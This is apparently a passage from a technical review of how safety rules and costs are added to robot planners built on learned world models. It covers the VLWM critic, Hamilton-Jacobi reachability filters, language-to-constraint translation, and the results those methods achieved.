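None of the three changes produces a pair in which both plans reach the goal but one does damage on the way. Carrying the glass over an open laptop is a valid next step, so the critic learns to assign it a lower cost. Chen and colleagues also trained on data for matching questions to text passages and on general preference data, where people or models had chosen between two answers to a query. Some answers may have been chosen because they were more cautious, but nothing in the training targets physical hazards.

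### How well the critic recognises a finished goal

To test the critic separately, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant steps to the end of plans that reach a goal. The critic scored each plan after every step, and the result counted as correct if the cost was lowest at the step that completed the goal. The table gives the percentage of correct results. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a general text-matching model with eight times as many parameters, was the strongest alternative.

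| Test cases | Chance | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | VLWM critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data: instruction videos | 8.9 | 68.0 | 98.4 |
| Own data: first-person video | 8.6 | 65.4 | 92.7 |
| **Own data: all** | 8.8 | 67.3 | 96.9 |
| Outside data: robot tasks | 12.3 | 65.6 | 72.9 |
| Outside data: WikiHow articles | 12.2 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| **Outside data: all** | 12.1 | 49.3 | 50.0 |

The 96.9% is for a task very close to one the critic had trained on, since the added steps again came from elsewhere. On the outside data, the critic was barely better than the general model. Those plans list actions without state descriptions, which probably explains some of the drop. When Chen's team removed the state descriptions from their own test cases, accuracy fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, and in one set of first-person kitchen videos it fell from 90.1% to 64.0%. But 88.1% is far above 50.0%, so differences in wording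 and noise in the outside data probably matter too.

The critic did worse at judging the order of steps. On one benchmark, it picked the correctly ordered plan out of four 45.4% of the time, which was a record but not far above the 25% expected by chance. Some of the errors may have come from the video captions it relied on, which another model wrote. The weakness still matters for safety because many safety rules are about order, such as switching off the power before opening a case.

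### What the 27% gain compares

The paper's abstract reports that system-2 planning raises VLWM's Elo score by 27% over system-1. Elo is a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. Here, five annotators saw a short video, a goal and two anonymous plans, and chose the plan they would rather follow. Across 550 comparisons, system-2 planning scored 1261, Llama-4 Maverick 1099 and a version of VLWM labelled "System-1*" 992. The 27% is the increase from 992 to 1261.

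According to the text, however, the system that scored 992 also used a critic, which picked the plan with the highest cost. So the comparison is between the plans that the critic rated best and worst, with a search over 20 candidates. This is good evidence that people tend to agree with the critic's ranking, but it doesn't show how much the search improves on a single plan written straight through. A typical single plan should fall between the best and the worst, so the gain over it is probably smaller.

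The percentage isn't meaningful, because every system started from an arbitrary rating of 1000. If they had all started from 2000, the same 269-point gap would have been a gain of about 14%. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of that size means the higher-rated system should win about 82% of direct comparisons.

VLWM also did well on benchmarks that compare its predictions with what people did next in a video. On one set of instructional videos, it got the next three steps exactly right in 27.9% of cases, compared with 21.8% for the best earlier system. A plan can differ from the video and still be good, but this accuracy is a reason to be cautious about relying on VLWM to foresee a particular accident. None of these evaluations measured safety. Annotators might have rejected a plan for being dangerous, but they were asked only which plan they would prefer to follow to reach the goal.

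### Adding a rule about liquids and electronics

Chen and colleagues write that "task-specific penalties or guard-rails can be incorporated into the cost function", so that the planner respects safety rules and preferences. They don't test this in their experiments or appendix, and none of the costs given for the example plans in the appendix includes a penalty.

An engineer who wants VLWM to keep liquids away from electronics could treat the critic's cost as the task cost and add a weighted safety cost. A search for words like "water" and "laptop" would take little compute, but it would also flag "Move the laptop away from the water." A language model could instead compare the predicted states with a written rule, or write a program to make the comparison. *SafePred* (2026) has a language model do the checking for agents that operate computers. The model predicts the risks of an action and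 checks them against a written safety policy. The paper's analysis of failures showed that such a check is limited by the quality of the model's reasoning and of the policy.

The engineer could also train a second critic on pairs of plans that reach the same goal, where only one plan in each pair puts water near electronics. But a ranking loss mainly teaches the critic which of two plans is worse. Adding the same amount to both costs leaves the squared term unchanged, so a cost of zero doesn't mean a plan is safe. The engineer would still need labelled examples to decide what level of cost is acceptable.

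The two costs also need a common scale. The appendix gives the lowest-cost and highest-cost plans for six goals:

| Goal | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make Chinese spring rolls | −4.44 | −0.59 | 3.85 |
| Make Kerala fish curry | −4.36 | −0.04 | 4.32 |
| Make beef tacos | −4.86 | 3.03 | 7.89 |
| Cook rice in a rice cooker | −4.31 | 3.91 | 8.22 |
| Replace a SIM card | −5.43 | 4.24 | 9.67 |
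| Use a tapping gun | −7.58 | 3.46 | 11.04 |

A penalty of 5 would outweigh any difference between the plans for spring rolls, but it would offset only about half of the difference for the SIM card. For other goals, the gap could be 11 or more. A hard constraint would avoid this problem of scale if the check gives a reliable yes or no.

The critic's cost can't serve as a check on whether a plan makes sense. The highest-cost plan for fish curry includes adding "Transition metal pieces" and has a cost of −0.04. The highest-cost plan for the SIM card has a cost of 4.24, although most of its steps look sensible. The plan with the lowest cost in the table is for a tapping gun, and it ends by filling the gun with "disposable scoops".

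### Hazards that the plan doesn't mention

Even a perfect check on the text can only catch hazards that the text describes. VLWM's training data came from a language model prompted to describe objects whose states the action changes and to ignore details that don't affect the task. A laptop under a moving glass of water doesn't change unless water falls on it, so an accurate description of the action could leave it out. The ten-step example plan for tomato and eggs likewise involves a hot pan and oil but doesn't mention burns or fire.

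An engineer could change the prompts to ask for nearby hazards, but would then have to produce new training data and retrain VLWM. The captions might also miss a small object, because the captioning model received each video segment as 32 frames of 320 by 320 pixels. Longer descriptions could also be a problem for the critic, because its training inputs held at most 1,536 tokens, roughly a thousand words for the goal and the whole plan.

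The actions may be too general for the critic to apply the rule. "Carry the glass to the table" describes both the route over the laptop and the route around it, so the two routes get the same cost. To separate them, VLWM would have to include the detour in the action, and whatever carries out the plan would have to follow it. Otherwise, the rule belongs in the lower-level controller that chooses the path.

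The critic could also counteract the rule. "Move the laptop to the shelf" is a sensible precaution before serving water, but it resembles a step from an unrelated task, which the critic has learned to penalise. The data prompts also specified actions that "meaningfully advance the task progress", which may have excluded precautions from the training plans. The rule's penalty would then have to outweigh both the extra effort of the precaution and the critic's penalty for it.

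Finally, the planner can only choose a safe plan if one is among the candidates. VLWM normally proposes the candidates itself, by imitating what people do in videos. Chen and colleagues allow another language model to propose plans when there are extra constraints. This may be the easiest way to get plans that mention the laptop, but VLWM would still have to predict what happens to the laptop.

### Tests of guardrails that predict in language

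The closest evidence comes from AI agents that use language models to predict risks before they act. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four models as agents in digital office work and simulated household tasks. They compared agents without these predictions, agents that could request them, and agents that had to submit each proposed action to a gate that predicted its consequences. If the gate blocked an action, the agent had to propose another. In the main tests, the same model made the predictions and chose the actions.

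The table shows results first without predictions, then with the gate. Safety adherence is a score out of 100 for staying within permitted tools, resources and information flows. Safe success is the percentage of household runs that completed the task and passed the safety checks.

| Model | Office work: safety adherence | Office work: task completion | Household tasks: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
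| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The gate improved safety adherence for all four models in office work, but it raised safe success in household tasks for only one. It also used about six times as many tokens in office work and three times as many in household tasks. Optional predictions helped less. With them, safety adherence in office work rose for two models and fell for the other two.

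Some of the gate's benefit doesn't seem to come from accurate prediction. With Qwen3.5-27B in office work, Zhao's team replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, and safety adherence rose by another 3.5 points while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety adherence reached 90.1 and task completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets very little done has fewer opportunities to break a rule. When they used the real result of each action, obtained by running it in an isolated copy of the environment, safety adherence was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions.

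If VLWM's cost included a safety penalty, the planner would always count it, whereas an agent can misread or ignore a warning. But the penalty would still depend on the prediction, and Zhao and colleagues found that several models missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the next action. Overall accuracy often held up because most actions were harmless, so a model could miss the dangerous ones and still be right about the rest. This supports the warning in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. Missing later risks is a particular concern for VLWM because it predicts a whole plan before choosing.

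### Grounded World Model

Grounded World Model, the planner from Li and colleagues that takes written instructions, also uses language in its cost but doesn't predict in words. For each candidate movement, it draws the robot's future positions on a black background and encodes these pictures together with the current camera image. A trained predictor then estimates how the rest of the scene will respond. The predictor works inside an existing video-language embedding model, which represents videos and text as vectors that point in similar directions when the text describes the video. The final part of that model, $B$, turns the predicted future $\hat z$ into one vector and the instruction $\ell$, together with the current image $o_t$, into another. The cost is

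$$C = -\cos\big(B(\hat z),\ B(\ell, o_t)\big).$$

This eliminates the separate critic, and the predictor was trained only on video and robot movements, without text. Skipping the predictor cut the planner's success rate on 288 simulated tasks from 87% to 9%, about what choosing randomly among the twelve movements would give. When the planner used recordings of the real futures instead of predictions, it succeeded 93% of the time.

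Li's team then trained a version on real robot data and tested it in new scenes:

| Test | Successes |
|---|---|
| Point at a named photograph (simulation) | 4 of 4 |
| Push a named cube at least 3 cm (simulation) | 153 of 300 |
| Pick up or place an object (simulation) | 70 of 70 |
| Same tasks, camera on the opposite side | 65 of 70 |
| Open a named drawer (simulation) | 5 of 6 |
| Pick up or place an object (real robot arm) | 55 of 60 |

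A planner that relies on a large vision-language model to identify objects succeeded in 66 of 70 simulated pick-and-place trials and 52 of 60 trials on the real arm. The pushing test, in which none of the other cubes moved in any of the 300 trials, comes closest to measuring safety. But the researchers did not add a safety rule to the cost in any of these tests. The instructions contained negations, such as picking up the object that is "neither a toy nor a container", which the planner got right every time, but these only identify the target and don't prohibit any actions on the way to it.

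For the rule about liquids, an engineer might add a second sentence, $r$, such as "a glass of water above a laptop", and penalise any future that matches it too well:

$$C = -\cos\big(B(\hat z), B(\ell, o_t)\big) + \lambda \max\big(0,\ \cos(B(\hat z), B(r, o_t)) - \tau\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and $\tau$ is the similarity at which the penalty starts. This has a clear advantage over VLWM. The predicted future represents a visual scene, so it can include the laptop without anyone mentioning it, and the two routes can get different costs. A separate term also seems better than a longer instruction. In the simulated tasks, success was 73% when the planner compared futures with the full instruction to pick up one thing and place it on another, and 87% when it dealt with picking and placing separately.

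Choosing $\tau$ could be hard. The planner only ranks candidates and never compares a score with a fixed threshold. In the simulated pick-and-place tasks, the chosen object's cosine similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, was between 0.007 and 0.105 higher than the runner-up's. From the opposite camera, the planner chose the wrong object for "the yellow object" by 0.002, because the banana looked small and was in the gripper's shadow. A laptop partly out of view might cause a similar error. Someone looking for the mistake also couldn't read the predicted vectors the way they could read VLWM's text.

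Li's robot avoids collisions because a conventional motion planner generates collision-free paths from measured shapes. The language cost ranks only those paths. The planner can keep the arm from hitting a laptop, but it treats a glass of water above the laptop the same as one above any other object of that shape.

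## Turning written rules into costs and constraints

The planner from Li and colleagues compares a whole sentence with a whole predicted scene. Most robots that follow written safety rules instead turn the sentence into a formula about distances and speeds. Suppose someone tells a delivery robot to "stay away from the wet floor". If $W$ is the wet area and $d(x, W)$ is its distance from a robot in state $x$, the rule might become

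$$l(x) = d(x, W) - b,$$

where $b$ is a buffer distance. The failure set is then every state in which $l(x) \le 0$. To write this formula, the system has to find the wet area, decide that distance is what matters and choose a number for $b$. It also needs to know whether breaking the rule adds to the cost of a plan or rules the plan out. The meaning of the sentence can change at any of these steps.

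### From a sentence to a formula

Clear water on a floor is hard to see, so a robot may find the warning sign and miss the puddle. If $W$ is the sign, the robot can avoid it and still drive through the water. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called CORE. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, picks an object and a spatial relation, here AROUND(wet_floor_sign). CORE then finds the sign in the camera image and widens its outline to include the floor nearby, though this is still a guess about where the water is.

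The wording of a description also affects the size of the forbidden area. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) gave an object detector several descriptions of the same workout area in a simulated home. The description "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room.

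Distance is ambiguous. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to interpret the command "Stay away" in light of a demonstrated movement. Its prompt suggests that height matters for a bulky table, while horizontal distance matters for a low object such as a laptop. A cup one metre directly above a laptop is far from it vertically, but only horizontal distance helps prevent a spill on it. For a wet floor, distance may be the wrong quantity to constrain, since a speed limit might be enough if the user is worried about skidding. The command also doesn't specify the buffer $b$, and a buffer of one metre could close a corridor that 30 centimetres would leave open.

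Santos and colleagues also compared a soft cost with a filter that enforces the same rule. With the soft cost, the planner heavily penalized any path through the forbidden area. In the home gym, it found no alternative path and the robot collided. In a hallway with an expensive rug, the robot slowed down but still drove over the rug. With the filter, the robot obeyed the rule in both scenes, although the filter overrode the planner 24% of the time in the gym and 62% in the hallway. The comparison covers only two scenes, and the filter had the added advantage of accounting for disturbances that the planner ignored. The filter needed about 3 seconds to take in a new rule. When the command came too late, the robot could only leave the forbidden area as fast as possible.

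A translation can be a well-formed formula and still be wrong, so *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines accuracy as the probability that the formula is equivalent to the one the user intended. In *TESS* (2026), a planner for household tasks, 96.0% of translations were correct. One error turned an instruction to go to a dishwasher "and close it" into the goal of being close to the dishwasher. The planner's simulations were a bigger weakness than its translations. Replacing the simulations with correct ones raised the success rate by 10.5%, compared with 2.0% for the translations.

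### A language model for the task, fixed constraints for safety

One response to translation errors is to keep the safety rules out of the translation. Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems*, propose that a language model should turn the user's request into a task cost, while engineers write the safety constraints in advance. At each step, the planner solves

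$$\min_{u}\ C_{\text{task}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),\quad l(x_k) \ge 0,\quad V_s(x_h) \ge 0,$$

where $u$ is the sequence of control commands, $f$ is a known formula for the robot's motion and $x_h$ is the last state in the plan. The function $V_s$ gives the largest safety margin that the robot can still maintain from a given state. It comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for working out which states make failure unavoidable.

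The last constraint is there because the planner looks only a fraction of a second ahead. A car driving fast towards a wall may not hit it within 0.2 seconds, but by then it may be too late to brake. Requiring $V_s(x_h) \ge 0$ rules out such a plan.

Wang and colleagues tested this in simulation on a car that had to reach a goal among obstacles and on a six-joint arm carrying a cup of coffee. The baseline had the same obstacle constraint but not the constraint on the final state.

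| Test | Steps planned ahead | Success with final constraint | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Car | 20 | 100% | 90% |
| Car | 40 | 99% | 98% |
| Arm | 15 | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

The final constraint made the most difference when the system planned only a short way ahead. The experiments used hand-written distances to a goal as task costs, with no language model, so there were no translation errors to measure. The claim that the constraints would hold even if a language model hallucinated or came under attack rests on the structure of the problem, in which the constraints don't include the task cost.

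That argument holds only if the formula for the robot's motion and the function $V_s$ are correct. Wang's team could compute $V_s$ on a grid for the car, which has four state variables. The arm has twelve, so they trained a network to approximate $V_s$. They acknowledge that this removes the formal guarantee.

Engineers can mistranslate rules too. The team limited the acceleration of each joint to stop the arm from spilling coffee, but an arm could obey those limits while slowly tipping the cup upside down.

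### Constraints from the user's own words

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) lets users add constraints while a robot is running, so they can cover hazards that weren't there beforehand, such as a new puddle. GPT-4o turns each instruction into a template with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. Image models find the object, and a depth camera places it on the robot's map.

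A safety filter then checks each command from the robot's planner. It simulates 50 action sequences in each of two rounds, again using a known formula for the robot's motion, and scores each sequence by its smallest safety margin. In the simpler of two versions, the robot follows the planner's command if that leaves a large enough margin, and otherwise switches to the safest sequence found. The planner also routes around the forbidden areas, so avoiding them doesn't depend on the filter alone.

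Vague instructions need a formula as well. For "be extra careful near stairs", the paper gives

$$l(x) = \max\big(d(x, \text{stairs}),\ \min(v_{\max} - v,\ \omega_{\max} - \omega)\big),$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed and $\omega$ its turning speed. The robot can therefore comply either by staying away or by moving slowly. However, the printed definition of the failure set subtracts the buffer from this whole expression. With a buffer of 0.5 metres and a speed limit of 0.3 metres per second, even a robot standing still within half a metre of the stairs would count as breaking the rule. "Be careful" would have become "keep out". The software may avoid this, for example by setting the buffer to zero for such rules.

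Feng and colleagues tested 22 rules in simulated homes, gardens and public spaces, with five runs for each rule. The table compares their filter with one that accounts only for physical obstacles.

| Type of rule | Example | Runs | Rule kept with language filter | Rule kept with obstacle-only filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out | Avoid rugs | 20 | 100% | 25% |
| Don't go beneath | Avoid going beneath the table | 25 | 100% | 80% |
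| Keep a distance | Stay 0.25 m from cars | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Slow down | Move slower around the bed | 30 | 93% | 17% |
| Combined | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 15 | 93% | 33% |
| Implied | Fruits can fall from the trees | 10 | 100% | 0% |

The robot broke a rule in about 3 of the 110 runs with the language filter, compared with 75 with the obstacle-only filter. It was less reliable at finishing the task, reaching the goal without breaking a rule in 92% of runs with "beneath" rules but only 60% of runs with implied rules, where all the other runs timed out. Feng's team also tested the new filter with the object detection method from Santos and colleagues. With that method, the robot followed 70% of the keep-out rules, and 45% of those runs timed out because the forbidden areas were too large.

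GPT-4o translated the instructions correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other 8. It never produced a wrong rule without asking, which is encouraging, but the attempts covered only 12 instructions. The simulations also gave the robot noise-free sensors and its exact position. In a single demonstration on a real robot in a cluttered office, the system enforced "Don't go under the standing desk".

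The template has no field for time or exceptions, so a user couldn't express a rule like "stay off the wet floor until it dries, unless there's a fire." Feng and colleagues suggest adding fields as language models improve.

### A stored set of textual rules

Users are unlikely to repeat every relevant rule for every task. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores the rules as sentences and selects those that apply to each scene. GPT-5.5 describes the camera image in words. A small network combines this description with the task and gives every stored rule a positive or negative score. GPT-5.5 then receives the rules with positive scores and writes a plan made up of simple steps, such as grasping an object or putting it down.

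The network has to select rules by more than similarity of topic, because a rule about liquids near electronics resembles any task involving a cup but applies only if there are electronics nearby. Wu and colleagues trained the network on 50 tabletop scenes and tested it on 50 new ones, with three tasks per scene and 93 rules to choose from. As a baseline, they selected the same number of rules by similarity of meaning.

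| Selection method | Applicable rules found | Selected rules that applied | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 37.5% | 40.2% | 2.7% |
| Similarity of meaning | 24.3% | 26.1% | 0% |

The trained network did better, but it missed more than 60% of the rules that applied. The system therefore depends heavily on its Safety Inspector, a fine-tuned vision-language model that receives the task, the image, the selected rules and the plan. The Inspector either approves the plan or returns a corrected set of rules for the planner to try again with. After three failed inspections, the system calls for human help.

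Three versions of the Inspector made the right decision in 90.0%, 96.7% and 97.7% of 390 test cases. These figures combine two kinds of error, passing unsafe plans and rejecting safe ones, and only the first lets the robot do harm. Allowing several attempts also gives unsafe plans more chances to pass. If the Inspector wrongly passed 5% of unsafe plans and its errors were independent, a planner that kept writing unsafe plans would have one approved within three attempts 14% of the time.

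Wu's team tested the complete system on 50 scenes in groups of ten. It started with no training on these scenes and learned from the Inspector's corrections after each group. Human reviewers agreed that the final plan was safe and completed the task in 16 of the 50 scenes (3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 in successive groups). The team doesn't report how many of the other 34 ended with an unsafe plan, an incomplete one or a call for help. The two groups in which the network found the largest share of applicable rules had the lowest pass rates, but with so few scenes this may be chance.

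In a demonstration on a real robot, the system moved a pair of scissors out of the way before putting a roll of tape on a shelf. It works only on the list of steps, while other software handles collision avoidance and controls the arm's motion.

### Written rules in learned world models

None of these systems uses a learned world model. Wang's and Feng's planners and the filters in CORE and in Santos and colleagues' system simulate motion with known equations, while Wu's Inspector evaluates a plan from an image and text without simulating the motion. Known equations make written rules easier to translate because, unlike a latent state, their state has a variable for the robot's position, which a program can use to calculate the robot's distance from a puddle on a map.

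One way around this is to ask the model about the future in words. *Semantic World Models* (2025) describes a model that takes an image and a sequence of actions and answers questions about the result. An engineer could ask "Will the robot be on the wet floor?" about every candidate plan and add a cost whenever the answer is yes. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets a user specify a forbidden situation with an image, much as DINO-WM does with goals. However, it assumes that the image was part of the world model's training data, so a photograph of a new kind of spill might not work.

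*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single filter that takes the written rule as an input. The filter works on the internal representation of a robot policy and estimates the safety of each action without a rollout. In a simulated task, a robot had to move a block while avoiding named objects, such as a milk box or a wine bottle. The filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt removed dropped from 62% to about 6%. In a separate test that steered the arm towards the forbidden object, the arm hit familiar objects in 26% of runs and unfamiliar ones in 52%.

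Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models could supply the training labels by judging from an image whether the robot had broken a written rule. Of the eleven models tested, the best overall recognised 56.4% of violations and wrongly flagged about 5% of safe images. Several models labelled almost every image safe. The researchers therefore defined violations using exact distances from the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have.

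### Keeping safety constraints out of the language model's hands

Wang and colleagues' argument for fixed constraints is sound within limits. If a language model misreads a delivery instruction and sends the robot towards a staircase, a fixed rule about stairs can still stop the robot. It may deliver the package to the wrong room, but it won't fall down the stairs as long as it detects them and its predictions are right.

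Fixed rules can miss hazards that nobody listed. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) argues that no one could list all the common-sense rules that a general-purpose robot needs. For example, a robot told to clean the kitchen shouldn't mix bleach with ammonia, and a robot tidying a bedroom shouldn't leave a blanket on a space heater. General limits on speed and force would reduce the harm from some unlisted hazards, such as a slippery floor, but they wouldn't stop a robot from mixing bleach with ammonia.

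Language models can fill part of this gap. CORE infers rules from the camera image without a user naming any hazards, and it prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as baselines without this reasoning. However, it must recognise a hazard before the robot enters it. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) points out that CORE also marks the same hazards whatever the robot is doing, so it would treat a laptop as the same hazard whether the robot was carrying a book or water. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), the system instead prompts the user to write a new hazard template when a task seems hazardous but matches nothing in its library. This still depends on the system detecting that the task is hazardous.

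A reasonable compromise is to let language add constraints but never remove the fixed ones. Santos and colleagues' robot does this by adding each new forbidden area to the obstacles already on its map. A mistranslation should then make the robot too cautious at worst, unless it can't satisfy every constraint at once, in which case an added rule can still lead to a collision. In their test on a real robot, the planner without the filter avoided an area marked with caution tape and hit ordinary obstacles instead. Feng's filter could have a similar problem because it uses only the smallest margin across all rules. If no safe sequence exists, it scores driving 10 centimetres onto a rug no better than driving 10 centimetres into a wall. Ranking the fixed rules above the added ones would avoid this.

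Some rules also have to end, for instance when the floor dries. But if language can relax a rule, a wrong or outdated description becomes dangerous again. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) had a language model set the cost weights for a simulated car from a description of the traffic. One description said that the car had safely joined its lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. Compared with the weights from a more cautious description, the weight on speed was about 2.5 times as high and the adjustable weight on collision risk was a third lower. When the researchers used these weights before the car had merged, it crashed.

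The car's cost also included a very large penalty for any path with a collision probability above 5%, and the language model couldn't change this penalty. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues blame the description for the crash and don't explain why the penalty failed to prevent it. Every path the planner sampled may already have been above 5%. Each would then have received the same penalty, and the planner's choice between them would have depended on the weights set by the language model.

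## Learned detectors of unsafe states and the filters built on them

Spilling is harder to define with a formula than keeping a metre away from a puddle, because whether sweets fall out of an open bag depends on how the bag folds, where the sweets lie and how fast the gripper moves. But almost anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used judgements like this to train a detector of failures in a world model's latent space, then built a safety filter on top of it.

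### Training a failure classifier

Their robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model was a version of DINO-WM, trained on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled the Skittles. The researchers hand-labelled the images that showed a spill.

The encoder turns each image into a latent state $z$, and a small network, the classifier $\ell$, turns $z$ into a single number. Training makes this number positive for safe images and negative for failures by minimising

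$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\ m - \ell(z)) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \max(0,\ m + \ell(z)),$$

where $m$ is a small positive constant. With $m = 0.5$, an output of 0.2 adds 0.3 to the loss if the image is safe and 0.7 if it shows a failure. Without $m$, the classifier could reach zero loss by giving every image a zero.

The failure set is then every latent state with a negative output:

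$$\mathcal{F} = \{z : \ell(z) < 0\}.$$

The classifier works on predicted latent states as well as on encoded images, so it can check a rollout for spills that haven't happened yet. However, the labels are only yes or no, so an output of −0.9 doesn't mean a bigger spill than −0.5.

### States from which failure is inevitable

A robot that only avoids the failure set can still spill the sweets. Once the arm has yanked the closed end of the bag upwards, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even though none are on the table yet. Nakamura's team showed the same problem in a simulated task, where an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded sequence, the red blocks had begun to tip by step 14, when no action could keep them upright, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over.

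The robot therefore has to avoid a larger set, which also includes every state from which failure is inevitable. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method behind Wang and colleagues' final constraint, finds this set by computing a value function $V$. The function satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value of a state is either its own safety margin $\ell(z)$ or the value of the best state the robot can reach next, whichever is lower. Applying the equation at every later step gives

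$$V(z_0) = \max_\pi\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(z_t),$$

which is the lowest margin the robot will ever have if it does its best to avoid failure. If this minimum over time is negative, failure is inevitable.

Suppose the margin is 1 when the bag is at rest, 0.6 just after a yank and −1 once the sweets have spilled. If every action after a yank leads to a spill, the yanked bag has a value of $\min(0.6, -1) = -1$, although the classifier's output of 0.6 looks safe. The bag at rest should have a value of 1, because the robot can leave it alone.

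The equation doesn't guarantee that answer. For the bag at rest it becomes $V = \min\{1, \max(V, -1)\}$, and every number between −1 and 1 is a solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that the equation is not a contraction: applying it repeatedly to two different guesses need not bring them closer together. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1:

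$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The only solution for the bag at rest is now 1.

However, discounting can hide delayed failures. If the sweets fall out $n$ steps after the yank and the margin stays at 0.6 until then, the value just after the yank is $0.6 - 1.6\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is positive whenever the delay is ten steps or more, so a bag that is certain to spill would count as safe. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the value stays negative for delays of up to about 9,800 steps. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also warns that some discounted versions change what the value function means.

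Nobody can solve the equation exactly for a latent state with thousands of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated the solution with reinforcement learning inside the world model's rollouts. One network learns to estimate the value, and another learns a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest value. This training doesn't require the robot to spill any more sweets, but the world model's training data must include some spills for it to predict them. In a simulated driving task, the fallback policy avoided an obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where avoiding it was possible, compared with 246 for a policy that received the car's true position.

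### Overriding an action

When a planner, a policy or a person proposes an action $a_{\text{task}}$, the world model predicts the next latent state and the filter checks its value:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V\big(f(z, a_{\text{task}})\big) > \epsilon,\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback policy. The threshold $\epsilon$ would be zero if the value function were perfect. Nakamura's team set it to 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors. In the invented example, the filter replaces the yank before it happens, because the predicted next state has a value of −1. A check on the classifier's output alone would let the yank through.

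They tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end because the bag in its training demonstrations was secretly sealed. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of them. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The filter didn't impair a well-trained policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. It also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags.

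The filter depends on the world model in other ways too. Errors in the model's predictions carry over into the value function, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out, and Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore count highly uncertain predictions as failures. The latent state may also lack the relevant information altogether, such as the temperature of a pan that the robot observes only through a colour camera, an example from Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

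### Why adding the margin to a summed cost is different

An engineer could skip the value function and put the classifier's output straight into the planner's cost. Consider two invented plans:

| Plan | Margin at each step | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spills at the third step | 0.8, 0.6, −0.5, 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Never spills | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the planner subtracts the sum of the margins from the task cost, it will favour the plan that spills, because three steps with comfortable margins outweigh one failure. Using the minimum margin over time avoids this.

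A safety cost of $\max(0, -\ell(z))$, which penalizes only negative margins, ranks the two plans correctly. But the engineer then has to choose a penalty weight again, and the penalty would depend on the size of the margin, which means very little. The sum also misses a spill that happens just after the rollout ends, unless the planner also checks the value of the last state, as Wang and colleagues' planner does.

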